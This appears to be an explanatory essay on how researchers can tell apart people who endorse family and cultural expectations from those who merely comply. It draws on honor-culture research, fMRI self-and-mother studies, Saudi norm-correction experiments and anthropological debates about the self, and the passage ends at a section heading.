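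People who grant recognition can also threaten to withhold it. Uskul and colleagues report that people who lose honor may face gossip, discrimination and exclusion from groups that matter to them. The person who does what is expected may also not be the one who benefits most. In traditional honor codes, a man's standing depends partly on the sexual conduct of his wife, sisters and daughters, so a woman's obedience may protect her brother's reputation at the expense of what she wants. In studies in Turkey and the southern United States, men believed more strongly than women that both sexes should follow their honor codes.

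In the worst cases, families attack or kill women whom they accuse of dishonoring them. Ashokkumar and Swann (2022), who studied honor in India, argue that an ordinary wish to stay on good terms with one's community can lead people to endorse violence against relatives who break its rules. An uncle who supports such violence might sincerely want his neighbors' respect. If his niece obeys because she fears him, she is complying, even if the rest of the family values its reputation.

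### A public accusation

False accusations are a good test of what honor involves, because the accused may lose respect despite having done nothing wrong. An article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes how people in honor cultures retaliate against such accusations to restore their reputations.

In a hypothetical example, Emre is a grain merchant in a small Turkish town. In front of a dozen farmers, his main supplier, Kemal, wrongly accuses him of using false weights. Emre decides to take his scales to the market, invite anyone to test them, and tell Kemal publicly that their business is over. He wants to do this but dreads it, because it will cost him a fifth of his yearly income and Kemal has a temper.

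Emre's dread doesn't show that he is merely complying. He might have dropped Kemal anyway because he dislikes working with liars. He might go to the market for his father, who founded the business and can't bear to hear the family called cheats, or because he believes an honest man owes his customers an answer. Or he might go only because the neighbors would call him a coward if he stayed home.

If Emre would still end the partnership after Kemal accused him in private, and would lose just as much by doing so, fear of the neighbors can't be his only reason. We would learn little from how Emre responds to a public apology from Kemal the night before. He would probably be relieved on any of these readings, since he would have his good name back without a confrontation.

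One could also ask Emre whether he would rather live in a town where nobody believed an accusation without proof. If he says yes, he prefers confronting Kemal to keeping quiet only because his neighbors would take his silence as a confession, and he is paying a fifth of his income for respect they could have given him for free. But he might say no, because he would take little pride in a good name he never had to defend.

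## Do brain studies show that close others are part of the self?

Emre could tell a researcher that he would confront Kemal whatever the neighbors thought, just because that answer makes him look good. Psychologists use brain measurements partly because people can't easily adjust them to make a good impression. Kitayama and Salvador (2017) make this argument in *Culture Embrained* and add that people may not recognize what their culture has taught them, so they can't report it.

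The best-known result is that Chinese participants used the same part of the brain to judge their mothers as to judge themselves. If this means that the mother is part of the self, as the theory of interdependent self-construal predicts, then a daughter who does what her mother wants might be satisfying a wish of her own. But using the same brain region for both judgments may not mean that the mother is part of the self, and even if she is, the daughter may not share her wishes.

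### Judging oneself and one's mother

In the basic task, a person lies in a scanner, reads adjectives such as "brave" or "untidy", and decides whether each one describes her, her mother or a public figure. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where neurons have been more active. Researchers subtract the activity for the public figure from the activity for the self to remove what the two judgments share, such as reading a word and pressing a button. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, is usually more active when people judge themselves than when they judge the public figure.

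Zhu, Zhang, Fan and Han (2007) gave this task to 13 Chinese and 13 Western students. In both groups, the region was more active for the self than for the public figure. It was also more active for the mother than for the public figure, but only in the Chinese students. The researchers concluded that Chinese people use this region to represent both themselves and their mothers, while Westerners use it only for themselves.

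*Neural representations of close others in collectivistic brains* (2012) again found comparable activity for self and mother in Chinese adults. But *Neural Representations of the Self and the Mother for Chinese Individuals* found that fathers and friends did not produce the same pattern as mothers, and suggested that this is because mothers do most of the childcare. If so, the result doesn't extend to close others in general, and it might not apply to the student's father, who pays her fees and wants her to be a doctor.

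Other researchers used cultural symbols to prime bicultural people. *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* describes a study in Hong Kong in which brain activity for self and mother overlapped after participants saw Chinese symbols but not after they saw Western ones. In a study of Asian Americans, priming changed how the region responded to general descriptions ("I am polite") compared with descriptions tied to a setting ("I am polite when I talk to my mother").

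These results don't fit the usual interpretation well. Oyserman (2023) notes that cultural neuroscientists have generally assumed that growing up in a culture gives people stable, culture-specific brain patterns. If seeing a few pictures can make a woman's brain activity differ between thinking about herself and thinking about her mother, her mother was not a fixed part of her self. Priming may also be no more reliable in brain studies than it was in the pronoun experiment.

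### What the pooled studies found

Han and Ma (2014) pooled 35 fMRI studies that compared East Asians and Westerners. When people thought about themselves or others, Westerners had stronger activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which researchers often associate with judging what is relevant to oneself. East Asians had stronger activity in the upper part and in the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. Researchers often associate these areas with working out what other people think.

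Consistent with this, *Sociocultural patterning of neural activity during self-reflection*, by Ma, Bang and colleagues, reports that Danish adults had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex than Chinese adults when judging themselves. The 2026 review *Understanding stress from a cultural perspective* also links a more interdependent self-construal to more activity in the temporoparietal junction, and less in the medial prefrontal cortex, when people consider their own social attributes.

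This meta-analysis is better evidence of a cultural difference than the 2007 study of 26 students. It suggests that East Asians more often consider how others see them when they think about themselves. That is different from including others in the self, because someone who tries to work out what her aunts think of her is treating their minds as separate from her own. Meta-analyses like this one usually combine the brain locations where studies found a difference, so studies that found none have little influence on the result.

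### From one region to one self

Small samples are a particular problem here because the argument depends partly on finding no difference. With 13 people, a test comparing self and mother would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about six times in ten. The finding of "comparable activity" may therefore just mean that the sample was too small to reveal a difference. Likewise, the 13 Western students may have responded to their mothers, but too weakly for the researchers to detect.

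Some American studies have found overlap between the self and close others. Seger and colleagues (2004) reported similar patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex for both, and Ochsner and colleagues (2005) found no difference there. But Heatherton and colleagues (2006) found more activity for the self than for a best friend. The follow-ups with Chinese adults and with bicultural people in Hong Kong had no separate Western group, so they support the 2007 finding about Chinese participants better than they support the contrast between cultures.

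A scanner also measures activity coarsely, typically in cubes about three millimeters wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. One set of neurons could respond to the self and a neighboring set to the mother, and the scan would show the same active spot for both.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation. People know much more about their mothers than about a public figure, have stronger feelings about their mothers, and can more easily recall times when their mothers were brave or untidy. Students who talk to their mothers every day may recall such times even more easily. To rule out familiarity, researchers would need to compare the mother with someone the participant knows equally well but doesn't feel close to, such as a disliked roommate. The weaker results for fathers don't rule it out, because many Chinese children spend less time with their fathers than with their mothers.

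The region also responds to people who are not close. In *The Neural Representation of Relational- and Collective-Self*, it was more active when participants judged Chinese people as a group than when they judged whether a word was positive or negative, though less active than when they judged their mothers. The region may just respond whenever people think about what someone is like, although the result could also mean that the nation is part of the self too.

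Neuroscientists call it reverse inference when someone observes activity in a region and concludes that a particular mental process caused it. Poldrack (2006) used probability to show why this is often weak evidence. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the activity = odds before × (how often the region is active with that process ÷ how often it is active without it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the medial prefrontal cortex is active in 60 percent of tasks that involve thinking about oneself and in 40 percent of tasks that don't. A researcher who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a participant was thinking about herself should raise that estimate to 60 percent after seeing activity in this region. Activity would be much stronger evidence in a region that rarely responds to anything else.

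### From a shared self to a shared wish

Even if the brain does store what a woman knows about herself and her mother together, in the task she judges only what her mother is like, not what her mother wants or whether she wants it too. She might know that her mother is stubborn and exactly how disappointed her mother would be if she studied architecture, but still apply, and could even use what she knows to hide the application.

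People also reject some wishes that are undoubtedly their own. A man who has given up smoking may want a cigarette and be glad he didn't have one. So even if the mother's wish were literally one of the daughter's wishes, the daughter would have to weigh it against her others, and doing what her mother wanted might leave her strongest wish unsatisfied.

### Paying to help the family

Studies of reward address the question more directly because they measure how people respond when someone else gains. In *Gaining while giving*, Telzer, Masten and colleagues (2010) scanned 14 Latino and 11 White young people at the University of California, Los Angeles, most of whom were in college. On each trial, the participant had 3.5 seconds to accept or refuse an offer. A costly donation might take $2 from her and give her family $5, while a free reward might give her $4 without taking money from anyone.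 The researchers paid out one of the two rounds in real money.

Both groups accepted about two-thirds of the costly donations and nearly all the free rewards. The researchers then compared activity on the two kinds of trial in three brain regions that usually respond to rewards. Larger *t*-values in the table mean a clearer difference. With groups this small, a value of about 2.1 or 2.2 is significant on a standard two-sided test.

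| Region | White participants | Latino participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum | More active for own money (*t* = 2.38) | No clear difference (*t* = 0.34) | *t* = 2.18 |
| Dorsal striatum | More active for own money (*t* = 2.08) | More active for giving (*t* = 2.31) | *t* = 3.08 |
| Ventral tegmental area | More active for own money (*t* = 2.20) | Slightly more active for giving (*t* = 1.48) | *t* = 2.53 |

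The Latino participants responded more to giving than to gaining in some regions, but about equally to both in the ventral striatum, where researchers most often treat activity as a sign of reward. The differences between the groups are significant in all three regions on two-sided tests, but only the one in the dorsal striatum remains significant after a strict correction for testing three regions. In the ventral striatum, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 standard deviations, which is negligible, to about 1.7, which is very large.

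These figures also compare one kind of trial with the other. Latino participants could show this pattern because giving excited them more than it excited the White participants, or because getting money for themselves excited them less.

Telzer and colleagues also drew on diaries that the participants had kept for two weeks, two years before the scan. Participants who had felt happier and more like a good son or daughter on days when they helped at home later showed more reward activity when they gave money to their families. So did those who had said their families were important to who they were. These links appeared in both ethnic groups, with correlations between .42 and .67.

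Some of these correlations are suspiciously high. Elliott and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 experiments and found that fMRI responses to tasks had an average reliability of about .40, meaning that the same person often gives rather different results on another day. If the questionnaires had a reliability of .80, even a perfect relationship would on average produce an observed correlation of only √(.40 × .80), or about .57. Three of the six correlations are higher than that, so they are probably overestimates unless these brain measures were unusually reliable. The direction of the relationship may well be right.

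Small studies can produce strong correlations by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish the strong ones. This matters for Kitayama and Salvador's claim that brain measures correlate more reliably than behavior does with how independent or interdependent a person is. They describe most of the evidence on Latinos as scant and preliminary.

### Why did the two groups give equally often?

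The Latino participants did not give more, although one might expect them to if giving was more rewarding for them. Telzer and colleagues consider this a strength, because the difference in brain activity can't be due to a difference in giving. It could also mean that the brain activity had little to do with why people gave.

A third possibility is that the two groups gave for different reasons. The White participants responded more to their own money but still gave some of it up two-thirds of the time. If reward activity measures personal satisfaction, they resemble Sen's committed person, who acts on principle despite expecting to be worse off. The Latino participants would be closer to having a relational preference. That would reverse the common stereotype that Latino children help their families out of duty and White children help when they feel like it.

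The researchers argue that if obligation alone had driven the donations, reward regions should not have responded. This assumes that duty is not rewarding in itself, but Indian participants' reports of satisfaction give us reason to doubt that. A second paper by Telzer, Masten and colleagues, *Neural regions associated with self control and mentalizing*, reports that giving to one's family also engaged regions associated with self-control. Perhaps its 25 participants had to resist keeping the money, which would be more consistent with a duty they endorsed than with an undivided wish to give. But those regions do many other things, so inferring self-control from their activity is another reverse inference.

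### Winning and making mistakes for a friend

Varnum, Shi and colleagues (2014) had Chinese participants gamble for themselves and for a friend. After a prime meant to make participants see themselves as independent, their ventral striatum responded more to their own winnings than to their friend's. After a prime meant to make them see themselves as connected to others, it responded about equally to both. This suggests that a friend's gain can be as rewarding as one's own, at least briefly and for small sums.

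Chinese participants don't always respond equally to winnings for themselves and for a friend. In *Motivational Hierarchy in the Chinese Brain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2016) used scalp electrodes to record brain responses while participants gambled for themselves, a close friend or their class. Winning produced a larger response when they gambled for themselves. This contradicts the idea that Chinese people value a friend's winnings as much as their own by default, though the study was not a repeat of the priming study because it used a different measure.

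Equal responses have also been found outside Asia. In *Win for your kin*, a Dutch study, mothers won money for themselves, for friends and for their adolescent children. Part of the ventral striatum responded about equally in all three cases, although the mothers said they enjoyed winning for their children and friends more than for themselves. Either they exaggerated, perhaps because they thought a good mother should feel that way, or the region doesn't register everything people mean by enjoyment. The study can't show which explanation is right, so we can't simply dismiss what people say on the basis of a brain response.

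Closeness seems to matter more consistently than nationality in this research. In *Social Closeness and Reward Sensitivity Enhance Corticostriatal Function*, the ventral striatum responded more to rewards shared with friends than to rewards shared with strangers. By contrast, Spaans, Peters and Crone (2020), in *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, found no overall response in that area when 160 young people in the Netherlands won money only for a charity. Participants with a stronger response to the charity's winnings tended to donate more afterwards. This link makes it more plausible that the response is related to caring about the outcome.

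*Error-related brain activity reveals self-centric motivation* (Park and Kitayama, 2013) examined mistakes rather than winnings. European Americans and Asians did a fast task with distracting symbols on the screen to earn points for themselves or for a friend of the same sex. Within about a tenth of a second of a mistake, the brain produces an electrical signal called error-related negativity. In European Americans, this signal was larger when they were working for themselves than for their friend. They also slowed down after mistakes made while working for themselves, apparently to avoid another. The Asian participants showed neither difference, and their more interdependent self-construals statistically accounted for the group difference in the brain signal.

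Participants may have cared about the friend's points as much as their own, or they may have dreaded letting the friend down, which could produce an equally strong brain signal even if they didn't want the friend to have the points. García Alanis, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Social context effects on error-related brain activity*, note that mistakes typically produce a larger signal when people are interacting with others. In another experiment, seeing a face made the signal stronger in Asian participants, which the researchers interpreted as a response to the threat of being judged.

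### What a reward response adds

Nobody gains or loses anything by judging adjectives, but a study of rewards can at least show whether a person responds to her family's gain as she does to her own. If the student's reward regions reacted strongly to her parents' pleasure at her enrollment, that would be some evidence that she wasn't complying unhappily. The evidence would be better if she had also given up money to please them and had said years earlier that she enjoyed helping them.

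Her response would not show which of the other readings was right. She might respond because she loves medicine, because her parents are happy, because she has done what she thinks a daughter should do, or because she is relieved that her father will keep paying. Harbaugh and colleagues (2007) found that parts of the striatum responded even when participants had no choice about giving to a charity, so the response doesn't show that someone gave willingly.

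Approval can be rewarding too. Izuma and colleagues found that the ventral striatum responded more to donations when other people were present. The young people in Los Angeles could expect their families to be grateful for the cash. To test whether this expectation explains the response, researchers could deliver some of the money anonymously, tell participants beforehand which donations these would be, and see whether they still produced the response.

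## How can willing agreement be told apart from silent dissent?

A person who gives money anonymously is probably not doing it to be thanked. Few family expectations can be tested this way, because parents can see whether their daughter went to medical school, and neighbors can see whether a wife goes out to work. People who know they are being watched may hide what they want, so many people may secretly oppose a rule that nearly everyone follows.

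The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. What people publicly say they want depends partly on what is socially acceptable, so it may differ from what they want in private. The student falsifies a preference if she tells her aunts she has always dreamed of medicine when she would rather design houses.

People who hide their views can also mislead one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) gives the example of white Americans in 1968, who greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Someone who complies in these circumstances is avoiding disapproval that most people around her don't feel.

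### What Saudi husbands thought of other husbands

Bursztyn and colleagues looked for pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15 percent of women had jobs in 2017 and husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives worked. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, all with some college education. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each man knew 15 of the others on average. They answered anonymously on their phones, seated so that nobody could read a neighbor's screen.

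Eighty-seven percent of the men said women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the man with the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low.

Some men might have said yes just to seem modern. To check this, the researchers ran a national online survey of about 1,500 married men of the same ages. One group read three statements about the labor market and said only how many they agreed with. Another group read the same three plus the statement about women, and also gave only a number. A man who agrees with three statements out of four doesn't reveal which three, so he has less reason to pretend. The researchers could still work out the level of support for the whole group:

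support = average number agreed with (four statements) − average number agreed with (three statements)

This method gave 80 percent, and asking directly gave 82 percent, so politeness probably explains little of the result.

In a later survey of 703 married men, 59 percent said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Men who very rarely discussed it underestimated support by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often. Silence may lead men to underestimate support, but they may also keep quiet because they already expect disapproval.

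### What happened after the correction

The researchers randomly picked about half of the men in the Riyadh study and showed them how the others in the room had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the answers, 32 percent signed their wives up, compared with 23.5 percent of those who had not (p = .033).

The information seemed to matter most to men who had not overestimated support. Their sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 percent, while the rate among men who had overestimated support barely changed. This pattern would be expected if the information made men less afraid of disapproval, but the difference between the two groups' changes was not statistically significant (p = .115).

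Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and analyzed answers from 381 of them.

| What the husbands reported | Had not seen the answers | Had seen the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
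| Average guess at neighbors' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for having a job. The numbers are small, with about 2 women interviewing for a job in the first group and 11 in the second. The researchers also relied on husbands' reports, and a man who has learned that his neighbors approve may be more willing to admit that his wife applied for a job.

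The experiment is good evidence that some of the men had been complying with a norm that most of their neighbors privately rejected. But two-thirds of the men who saw the answers still took the $5. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to work, or know that she doesn't want to.

Some of the men may also have changed their minds. A man who decides that women working is acceptable because his neighbors think so is acting on a new preference rather than one he already held. The researchers didn't ask for the men's opinions again. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working, those who saw the answers were about 11 percentage points more likely to sign up, but this group was too small for a reliable result.

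### What the women chose

The Riyadh experiment tested what husbands wanted, although their wives would do the work. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore ran another with about 300 women who had told a survey company they were interested in a job making calls from home. The company offered each woman a choice between that job and one interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20 percent more and covered transport. Before choosing, some women learned that 82 percent of young married men in the national survey supported women working outside the home.

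Among the women who didn't hear this, 18 percent chose the mall. Hearing it raised that share by 15 percentage points and raised the share who turned up for work there from 15 to 26 percent.

About two-thirds of the women who heard the figure still chose to work from home. Some may have liked working there, and some may have had children to look after. The figure was also about men in general, and some women may have known that their own husbands or fathers were in the other 18 percent.

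Evidence from other countries is limited. González earlier found that most male college students in a Kuwaiti sample thought women should work, but believed that most of their religious community would disapprove. In *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was very different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. So people may be wrong about one part of a norm and not another. The Institute for Gender and the Economy says more research is needed on whether telling people about others' attitudes will change behavior elsewhere as it did in Saudi Arabia.

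### Choosing what the boss would choose

Bursztyn and colleagues weakened an expectation to see who would stop following it. Savani, Morris and Naidu (2012), in *Deference in Indians' decision making*, strengthened expectations by reminding Indians and Americans of people in authority, then observed what they chose.

The researchers wanted to know why Indians might defer more. An Indian employee might have come to want what her manager wants. Or she might defer because she knows that people approve of it, while her own wishes stay the same. In the first case her liking should change along with her choice, and in the second only her choice should change.

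In one of the experiments, described in an article from Columbia Business School, students chose between a course that sounded fun, such as networking, and a technical one, such as modeling software cycles. Some first said which course their manager would prefer, and others said which their peers would prefer. Indian students were far more likely than American students to choose the technical course after thinking about their manager, but not after thinking about their peers. The Indian students therefore seem to have been responding to rank rather than to other people in general.

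When the researchers reminded Indian participants of authority figures without mentioning what those figures expected, the participants' choices changed but their evaluations of the options did not. In another experiment, such reminders affected what Indians thought they should do but not what they wanted to do. The researchers also expected the reminders' effect to grow over a short delay if participants had adopted the goal as their own, but the effect did not grow.

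This is evidence against a relational preference, at least for these choices. A student who wanted the technical course because her manager wanted it should have said she wanted it. However, the experiments could have missed a small change in liking.

They are less helpful for telling endorsed duty from compliance. Indians who deferred less felt more guilt, which suggests that they had broken a standard they accepted. Someone who only feared her manager would have little reason to feel guilty about a choice the manager would never see. But as Sen pointed out, people can do what is expected just to escape remorse, and guilt is consistent with that too.

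The result seems to conflict with Miller's finding that Indians expected to be just as satisfied when they helped family and friends out of duty. Both findings can be right, because obligations to a brother differ from obligations to a manager. Twenty years in a family might also change what someone wants in a way that a reminder lasting a few minutes probably would not.

Columbia Business School advises managers to ask for a subordinate's opinion before giving their own. The student's parents can no longer do this, because she has known since childhood what they hope for.

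### Who speaks for a culture?

Turiel (2012), in *Moral reasoning, cultural practices, and social inequalities*, argues that many accounts of harmonious cultures are one-sided because the researchers relied on people with power to explain how everyone lives. For example, a father may sincerely say that daughters in his village are happy to obey, while his own daughter might say otherwise, but only if asked without him present.

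Wainryb and Turiel (1994), in *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*, interviewed 88 adolescent boys and men from Druze and Jewish communities in Israel. The Druze are a religious minority whose families are traditionally headed by men. A second study included Druze girls and women in three age groups, with average ages of about 13, 17 and 38. Participants judged family conflicts in which a husband or father objected to something his wife or daughter did, or the reverse.

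Wainryb explains in *Moral Development in Culture* that participants' judgments depended greatly on who was objecting. When the man objected, both male and female participants said the woman should give way, citing her duties and role, but when the woman objected, they said the man was free to decide for himself. They applied something like the conjoint model of agency to wives and daughters, and the disjoint model to husbands and fathers.

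Most of the girls and women accepted that men had this authority but thought the men's demands were unfair. They also said that a husband might divorce his wife, throw her out or hurt her if she refused. One woman, who had a job and did all the housework, compared her day with a man's and asked Turiel's team, "who do you think deserves to get out a little and enjoy life?"

These interviews show that women who give way may only be complying, but not how often this happens. Every story began with a conflict, so the researchers learned nothing about occasions when a wife and husband wanted the same thing. A woman can also consider an arrangement unfair and still enjoy her part in it. For example, she may resent doing all the cooking but love to cook.

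Cultural psychologists have replied that complaints like these seldom challenge a culture's basic commitments. Menon and Shweder studied Hindu women in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar, who showed displeasure by complaining loudly, dragging their feet and withholding advice. Menon and Shweder saw these women as confident members of a moral order in which duty and self-discipline rank above liberty and equality. Wainryb objects that Menon and Shweder never say what would count as genuine opposition.

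This is a fair criticism, but her own position has a similar difficulty. She argues that a lack of complaints doesn't show that people accept their situation. If complaints still count as evidence of dissent, she also needs to say what would count as evidence of willing acceptance.

People give better evidence of their preferences when they think nobody will find out what they do. Turiel retells a story from the Moroccan sociologist Fatima Mernissi, who grew up in Fez in the 1940s. The men of her household kept a radio locked in a cabinet, and the women were not supposed to use it while the men were away. When young Fatima and her cousin let slip that they had been listening to it, the men realized that the women had copied the key. They questioned the women for two days, but nobody confessed. The women clearly wanted to hear the radio, but we can't infer from this what they thought about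 the rest of their lives there.

Wainryb also describes interviews by Mines (1988) with Indian men and women from many levels of society. They had personal goals that often conflicted with what others expected of them. Most said they had put off pursuing these goals until later in life, for example when relatives could no longer disinherit them. A researcher who met them at 25 might have concluded that they were content to do what others expected.

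Dissent and acceptance can also exist in the same person. Barakat (2023) interviewed twenty religious Druze women for *Pious Women Challenge Arrangements Anchored in the Dominancy of the Religious Discourse*. As the title suggests, she sees them as challenging some religious arrangements while remaining pious. *Gender Struggle Within Complex Religious Realities* describes how Druze women's daily struggles over personal choices have gradually changed social norms.

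### When people stop wanting what they can't have

The women with the radio knew what they wanted, but Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were concerned about people who no longer know, because they have adjusted their wishes to the little they can get. Philosophers call these adjusted wishes adaptive preferences. Wainryb gives the example of women who have never had access to education or paid work and no longer say they want either. In Nussbaum's view, people with so few options "can be said to have chosen only in a reduced sense."

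If this is right, even a sincere private answer can mislead. A woman who says, anonymously and after long thought, that she would rather stay at home might have answered differently if she had grown up with other options.

Troubling adaptive preferences are hard to identify because everyone's tastes adapt to what is available. People usually like the food they grew up with, for example, and this isn't seen as a problem. To call a preference adaptive in the troubling sense, an observer has to judge that the person's options were unjustly poor, which her choice alone can't establish. Wainryb reports that critics find it patronizing to tell people that they are mistaken about their own oppression. These critics add that others often use the image of women as helpless victims to justify limiting women's choices.

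The philosopher Serene Khader warns against assuming that deferential women lack a will of their own. A woman who defers may be knowingly making the best of bad options. Halabi, in *The Faith, the Honor of Women, the Land*, offers a possible example from interviews with 50 Druze university students, half of them women. He asked why the women accepted a double standard that expected them to be chaste but allowed men sexual freedom. He argues that they gave up that freedom in exchange for access to higher education and a respected position as guardians of morality.

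If Halabi is right, these women's desires aren't deformed. They want an education, and they comply with the rule about chastity because they can't get one otherwise, a condition men don't face. Someone who wanted to help them could offer the education without that condition.

### Five tests of one decision

The table applies five tests to the student who accepted a place at medical school. In the last three columns, she would choose architecture if she considered only her own taste. Each row changes only what its first column describes.

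| Test | Coinciding taste | Relational preference | Endorsed duty | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose in private: she can secretly ask the medical school to reject her, and her father would then pay for architecture | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask, because her parents still want her to be a doctor | Doesn't ask, and thinks it would be dishonest | Asks |
| Learn that others do not mind: her parents say truthfully that they would be just as happy to pay for architecture | Medicine | Probably architecture, since her reason for medicine has gone | Probably architecture, since they have released her | Architecture |
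| Learn what others really think: a survey shows that most neighbors would not look down on her, but her parents' hopes and her father's threat remain | Medicine | Medicine | Medicine, unless her sense of duty rested on what she thought the neighbors believed | Architecture if she feared only the neighbors and can find the fees; medicine if she fears losing her father's money |
| Be offered a cost-free exit: an aunt will pay for either degree and her parents promise not to reproach her, though they still hope for medicine | Medicine | Medicine | Medicine | Architecture |
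| Reflect at leisure: she has a year to think | Medicine, because she likes it | Medicine, because her parents want it | Medicine, unless she decides that she doesn't owe them this | Medicine, but she says she would rather be an architect |

Promising a student that she can change course without penalty is the best of these tests for compliance, because only a student who was complying will change course. The test works only if she believes the promise, and she won't if she expects years of silence at family dinners, whatever her parents say.

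A researcher who could also see what a student chooses when her parents don't mind could tell whether she likes medicine or is giving in to a threat.

The tests do much less to separate relational preference from endorsed duty, because the predictions for the two are nearly the same in every row. The student may be able to tell on reflection which one is motivating her, but then the researcher is relying on her account of her own motives. A sixth test might help, in which her parents tell her that she owes them nothing but that they would still love her to be a doctor. If she wants what they want, she still has her reason for choosing medicine, but if she was acting from duty, she may feel free to choose architecture. The test would fail if she thinks parents can't cancel a debt of gratitude just by saying so.

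The aunt's money wouldn't remove guilt, so a student who studies medicine only to escape guilt will look like someone who endorses her duty. The tests also don't detect an adaptive preference. If the student came to like medicine because nobody ever let her imagine anything else, she will pass every test of whether her own taste matches what others expect of her.

Researchers also have difficulty running more than one of these tests on the same person. Once the student's parents have told her that they don't mind, she can't go back to believing that they do. Researchers therefore usually compare groups, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with the husbands in Riyadh. Seeing the other men's answers led about nine more men in every hundred to sign their wives up, but researchers can't tell which men those were.

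## Is the line between private values and conformity itself a cultural assumption?

A researcher who runs any of these tests is looking for a gap between what the student wants and what her parents expect. Some anthropologists and philosophers think that the idea of such a gap comes from the West, and that psychologists who look for it in Mumbai or Kyoto are measuring people against a standard they don't hold. Critics bring a similar charge against AI methods that learn values from choices. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

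1. Asking whether someone followed her private values or conformed presupposes a self whose wants exist apart from its relationships.
2. People in some cultures do not understand the self in this way.
3. So anyone who uses the distinction in those cultures is imposing a foreign standard.

### Does the distinction need a separate self?

A want can exist "apart from" relationships in two senses. The student might have had it even if nobody had brought her up, though hardly any human wants are like that in any culture. Or it might now differ from what her parents want for her, wherever she got it. A want she got from her upbringing can still conflict with her parents' wishes, just as she can disagree with them in the language they taught her. We need only the second sense to say that she complied with their wishes against her own.

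The first premise is right about a cruder distinction, which treats every act as either expressing a private value or conforming. A student who wants to study medicine because her parents hope she will has a relational preference, which fits neither category. A researcher who uses only these two categories will probably count her as conforming, and may conclude that she has lost something even though she doesn't feel that she has.

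### Names and titles in Bali and Morocco

The best-known support for the second premise comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. *From the Native's Point of View* (Geertz, 1974) describes the Western conception of the person as a bounded, unique center of awareness, emotion, judgment and action, set off from other people and from its surroundings. Geertz calls this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". He had done fieldwork in Java, Bali and Morocco, studying the words, images and institutions through which people represent themselves to one another.

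In Bali, parents name their children "first-born", "second-born", "third-born" and "fourth-born", then start again with the fifth. They count stillborn children too, so the names don't reliably show the birth order of the living ones. Geertz argues that labels like these present a person as the temporary holder of a place in a permanent pattern. In the Moroccan town of Sefrou, what people called a man depended on who was speaking. One man's workmates in Fez called him a Sefroui. In Sefrou, people outside his tribe called him a Yazghi, after the tribe, while its members used narrower labels for the branch he came from.

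This is good evidence of how people identify one another, but weaker evidence of how they see themselves. The anthropologist Melford Spiro makes this objection in *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar" within the Context of the World Cultures?* (1993). He points out that Americans might identify someone as a Park Avenue gastroenterologist, and nobody concludes that the doctor has no private identity. Geertz himself calls Moroccans individualistic and even willful, and argues that because the labels reveal so little about a man, they leave him free to be pragmatic and opportunistic with others. Someone identified by his tribe can still know what he wants.

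### Describing an acquaintance in Orissa and Chicago

In *Does the Concept of the Person Vary Cross-Culturally?* (1984), Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne wanted to understand a way of thinking that does not separate a person, as a moral agent, from his or her social status. As Spiro recounts, they asked 70 people in Orissa, in eastern India, and 17 in Chicago to describe people they knew well. The Indians gave more concrete, context-dependent descriptions, such as "he supports his mother", and the Americans gave more abstract ones, such as "he is a good person". Shweder and Bourne concluded that people in Orissa do not distinguish the person from the role.

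The two groups differed in more than culture. Five of the Americans were counseling psychologists, six were nursery school teachers and six belonged to a college fraternity. They described the personalities of their colleagues or fraternity brothers. The Indians, half of whom were illiterate or had no formal schooling, described friends, neighbors or workmates, and the researchers asked them about behavior as well as personality. Asking how a neighbor behaves naturally invites answers such as "he supports his mother."

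Spiro also cites a 1987 study in which Noricks and colleagues repeated the American half with 83 randomly selected people in Chico, California, and asked about behavior too. The table compares the older people in Chico with the original groups.

| Group | Abstract descriptions | Context-free descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Chico, over 50 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Orissa | 35.2% | 50.4% |

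On abstractness, the older Californians were 32 points from the Chicago group and only about 7 from the Indians. The Californians are unlikely to have had an Indian conception of the person. Their age, the different instructions or the mix of people in the sample probably explains most of the gap, so we can't conclude from the original comparison that culture produced the difference between Chicago and Orissa.

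The figures for Orissa are percentages of descriptions, so most of the Indians may have used both kinds of description. Spiro goes too far when he takes the even split to mean that about half of the people there described others as most Americans did. His other objection, that the participants described acquaintances rather than themselves, is sounder. A man may mention his neighbor's duties to his mother while being well aware that he is reluctant to visit his own mother.

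### Is a daughter the sum of her roles?

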